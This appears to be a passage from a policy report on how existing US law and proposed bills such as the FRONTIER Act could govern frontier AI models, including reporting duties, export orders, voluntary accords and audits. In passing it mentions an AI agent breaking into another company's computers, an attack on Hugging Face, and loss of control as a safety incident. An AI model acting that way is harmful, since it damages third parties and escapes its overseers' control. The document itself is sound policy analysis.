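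The Defense Production Act ranked first partly because President Biden was already using it. Section 705 lets the President collect information for national defence "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". In October 2023 Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training runs, who held the model weights, how well the weights were protected, and safety test results. Critics objected that the Act is about production, not restriction. The Institute found this argument legally dubious but agreed that the order was unusual. The department had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of an industry, most recently of AI in 1994, but these reports had no end date.

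Section 705 is only a power to get information. A president could use it to learn that a model had failed a safety test, but would need some other power to keep the model off the market.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act might let a president require American companies to undergo safety evaluations before they sell AI subscriptions abroad, as the Institute suggested. However, the Act exempts "informational materials", which might include model weights. The 2026 tariff ruling does not exclude a safety condition, because such a condition is not a tax. But the ruling adds a further risk, since three justices applied the major questions doctrine to the Act.

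Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President, in a war or national emergency, shut down devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and could serve as a navigational aid beyond five miles. On a very literal reading, this might cover most data centres. No president has ever used this power, and shutting down a data centre would be a crude response to one faulty model.

The Institute concluded that a robust system of oversight "would almost certainly require new legislation". It also thought that presidents should not normally create a licensing system for a transformative technology without Congress, even if they found a way.

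### What has changed since the survey

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to put the reports on a regular schedule but had not finished it, so the reporting duty ended with the order. A later president could restore the duty, as long as Congress keeps the Defense Production Act in force. Hegseth threatened to use the same Act against Anthropic for nearly the opposite purpose, to get Claude without its usual restrictions.

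Federal contracts have also moved away from the Institute's idea that the government could use them to require safety measures. The law firm HSF Kramer describes proposed contract terms that would instead give the government free rein over the AI tools it buys. The same power to set conditions allows either kind of term, and the President decides which to use.

### Five duties that advocates want

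Supporters of a dedicated law mostly want testing before release, incident reports, licences for the most capable models, rules for internal use, and outside audits. Existing law has a partial version of each.

The FDA comes closest to being able to require testing of AI models, because it can review many medical devices before they go on sale. It does not have that power over a general-purpose model that nobody sells for medical use. The FTC could include a testing requirement in an order against one developer, but only after accusing that developer of breaking the law.

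Incident reporting exists for some physical products. Companies must tell the CPSC about dangerous defects in consumer goods, and NHTSA requires reports of certain crashes that involve automated driving. Neither duty applies when an AI agent breaks into another company's computers. The FTC had to send subpoenas to get records of security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Subpoenas can work when an incident is already public, as the attack on Hugging Face was, but an agency is unlikely to investigate an incident it has never heard of.

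Only export law comes close to requiring a licence for frontier models, and it does not let the government stop a release to Americans. It can affect a company's internal use of a model, as it did when the June 2026 order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. But the rule on deemed exports depends on an engineer's nationality and immigration status, not on what the model can do, so a team of US citizens could run the same model without permission.

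Outside audits are the easiest of the five to get under existing law. Most of the FTC's data security settlements required them, and the Institute thought the agency could seek similar settlements with AI developers one at a time. A president could also make audits a condition of federal contracts. Neither method would cover a developer with no FTC settlement and no federal contract.

### Agreements in place of duties

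Since June 2026 the Trump administration has tried to get some of these safeguards by agreement. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, set up a voluntary process for the government to examine advanced models before their release, mainly for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. In the opening section of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the President credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

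The order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. A May draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). HSF Kramer notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or clearance. As of late June, the administration had not published its procedures or its criteria for choosing models.

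The firm doubts that the process is voluntary, because a developer that stays out risks a sudden export control. Taking part doesn't reliably protect a developer either. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic gave the government an early look at its model and worked with officials to reduce the risks, but the Commerce Department still sent its letter on 12 June. Later that month, the administration reportedly asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group first. Requests like this can get a model tested much faster than a new statute could, but they leave the next developer unsure what the government will ask for.

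The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September, covers more of what advocates want. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls, which would give the auditors a common basis for their audits, are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

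The accord is voluntary. The FTC could sue a company that lied about keeping to it, but a company that openly withdrew would not be deceiving anyone.

Existing law could make such agreements more ambitious. Competing companies may hesitate to agree on shared safety standards or a joint pause in training because they fear an antitrust suit. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the President can approve voluntary agreements that help national defence, and the companies can then use that approval as a defence in court. The Institute thought this could support something like a licensing system, though a company could still refuse to join.

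### How Congress filled one gap

The Take It Down Act of 2025 deals with intimate images shared without the subject's consent, including AI-generated deepfakes. Several older laws covered part of the problem. A 2022 federal statute let victims sue the person who shared an intimate image, but it was unclear whether the statute covered fabricated images. Copyright law could force a website to remove a photograph the victim had taken herself, but it didn't help with fakes. Section 230 usually protected the websites that hosted the images. The FTC could use its ban on unfair practices against a business that traded in such images, but hardly against a teenager who made a fake of a classmate.

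Congress made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, whether the images are real or fake, with exceptions for purposes such as law enforcement. It also required websites and apps that host users' content to give victims a way to request removal. Hays Post's *Was your intimate image shared online without your consent* (2026), a local reprint of an FTC notice, explains that platforms must take down the image and any copies within 48 hours.

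The Act also treats a platform that ignores a valid request as if it had broken an FTC rule. The Commission can therefore seek civil penalties for a first violation without having to meet the unfairness test.

Platforms had until May 2026 to comply. That month the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites, according to Newsroom America. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told victims how to report a platform that misses the deadline. The FTC does not appear to have sued a platform under the Act yet. Victims cannot sue a platform under the Act themselves, so they depend on the FTC. The Act also does not ban making a fake that nobody publishes or threatens to publish.

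Both sides of the debate can use this example. Congress identified a specific harm and filled a gap in older law, as Chisholm recommends. The removal duty also covers both ordinary photographs and deepfakes, so it should not go out of date when the technology changes. On the other side, general laws had not closed the gap in the more than seven years since deepfake pornography first spread online.

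### The bills in Congress

The main House bill on frontier models is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that grow with the size of the developer:

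- Every frontier developer would publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks by the time it deploys the model. It would also report critical safety incidents, such as stolen weights or a loss of control, to a new official at the Commerce Department.
- Large developers, which have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI, would also publish a safety plan that covers internal use and undergo a yearly outside audit.
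- Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would hire a government-licensed verifier with access to their unredacted records at any time.

The Commerce Secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

The bill would therefore provide incident reports, audits and some control over internal use. It would not require a licence or a test that a model must pass before release. The verifier would judge whether a company's safeguards make a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the summary lists no penalty for failing to meet that standard.

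The FRONTIER Act would also leave most of the harms in the earlier examples to existing law. It defines a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The customer who inhaled chlorine gas and the child with the talking bear would still have to rely on the FTC, the CPSC or a private lawsuit.

After the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containing models (Kelley 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*). An earlier draft from the same two sponsors included whistleblower protections (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

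In September, Senate negotiators were working on a broader draft. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal separately pressed for a vote on a federal programme to assess AI systems. But at the end of the month, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks between Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled.

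The House was not much faster. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In a letter on 16 September, ten members from both parties urged House leaders to act on recent "warning shots" before a true catastrophe (quoted in Office of Representative Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*).

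The November elections improved the prospects of a federal AI law. Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who are competing to lead the party in the Senate, both promise to make AI a priority. Van Hollen's plan includes mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had published six principles for AI governance (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*).

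Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not become law before the new Congress meets in January. The Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) estimates in a letter that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so even then at least four Republicans would have to agree. In September, President Trump, who could veto the result, dismissed warnings about AI taking over the world as a hoax.

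### The case for relying on existing law

Chisholm and Ferguson are the main defenders of trying existing law first. The generality that Chisholm values is an advantage over the FRONTIER Act, whose threshold of 10²⁶ operations could soon be out of date. The FTC Act has no such threshold. The bill would let an official raise its threshold, but the sponsors' summary mentions no power to lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the bill would not cover those models.

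Congress could fix this problem by letting the official raise or lower the threshold, or by defining the covered models by what they can do. The Take It Down Act avoids it by defining the harm. The objection is therefore a better reason to draft a statute carefully than to have none.

Agencies can also act quickly under existing law, as the June export order and the FTC's October subpoenas showed. A new statute would have taken longer, because Congress would have had to pass it and it would then have needed detailed rules. But the June order was fast partly because the Commerce Department skipped the steps that make a rule predictable.

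House Speaker Mike Johnson makes a different argument, warning that Congress should not "smother American innovation" with burdensome rules (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). People can hold that view even if they think existing law leaves large gaps, because they may prefer the gaps to the burden of filling them.

### The case for a new statute

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* mainly objects that no current law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. It adds that all three leading developers have retreated from their own safety promises or found ways around them in the past two years, and that no outside standard stopped them. The lack of a required standard is the strongest reason to doubt that lawsuits are enough. A suit filed after a pathogen has spread would do little for the victims, and the developer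 might not have enough money to compensate them.

Defenders of existing law can reply that the threat of a lawsuit also helps prevent harm, because companies take care to avoid paying damages. This deterrent works for ordinary accidents, such as the one with the chlorine gas, but it is weaker for a disaster that could bankrupt the company, since a company cannot lose more than it has.

Rozenshtein worries about arbitrary use. He and ARI both want a defined procedure for restricting a model, and the FRONTIER Act would provide one, with protections that Anthropic did not have in June. The Commerce Secretary would have to make a written finding before issuing a final order, which would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The Secretary could issue a provisional order sooner, but it would last only 45 days. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary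 would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

A sceptic could answer that officials can abuse a new statute too, and that the President would control the people who enforce it. The bill partly addresses this by letting state attorneys general who opt in sue for penalties, so enforcement would not depend entirely on the federal government. It would also make its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But a Commerce Secretary might avoid this limit by citing another reason, such as the risk that a foreign military would obtain the model, and sending another export letter.

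A new federal law could also remove protections that people already have. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. Its sponsors, including Obernolte, have in mind laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. They want one national standard instead of differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). ARI would accept a narrow override only in exchange for a strong federal law. If Congress passed a weak law and also blocked the states, people could have less protection from frontier models than they do now.
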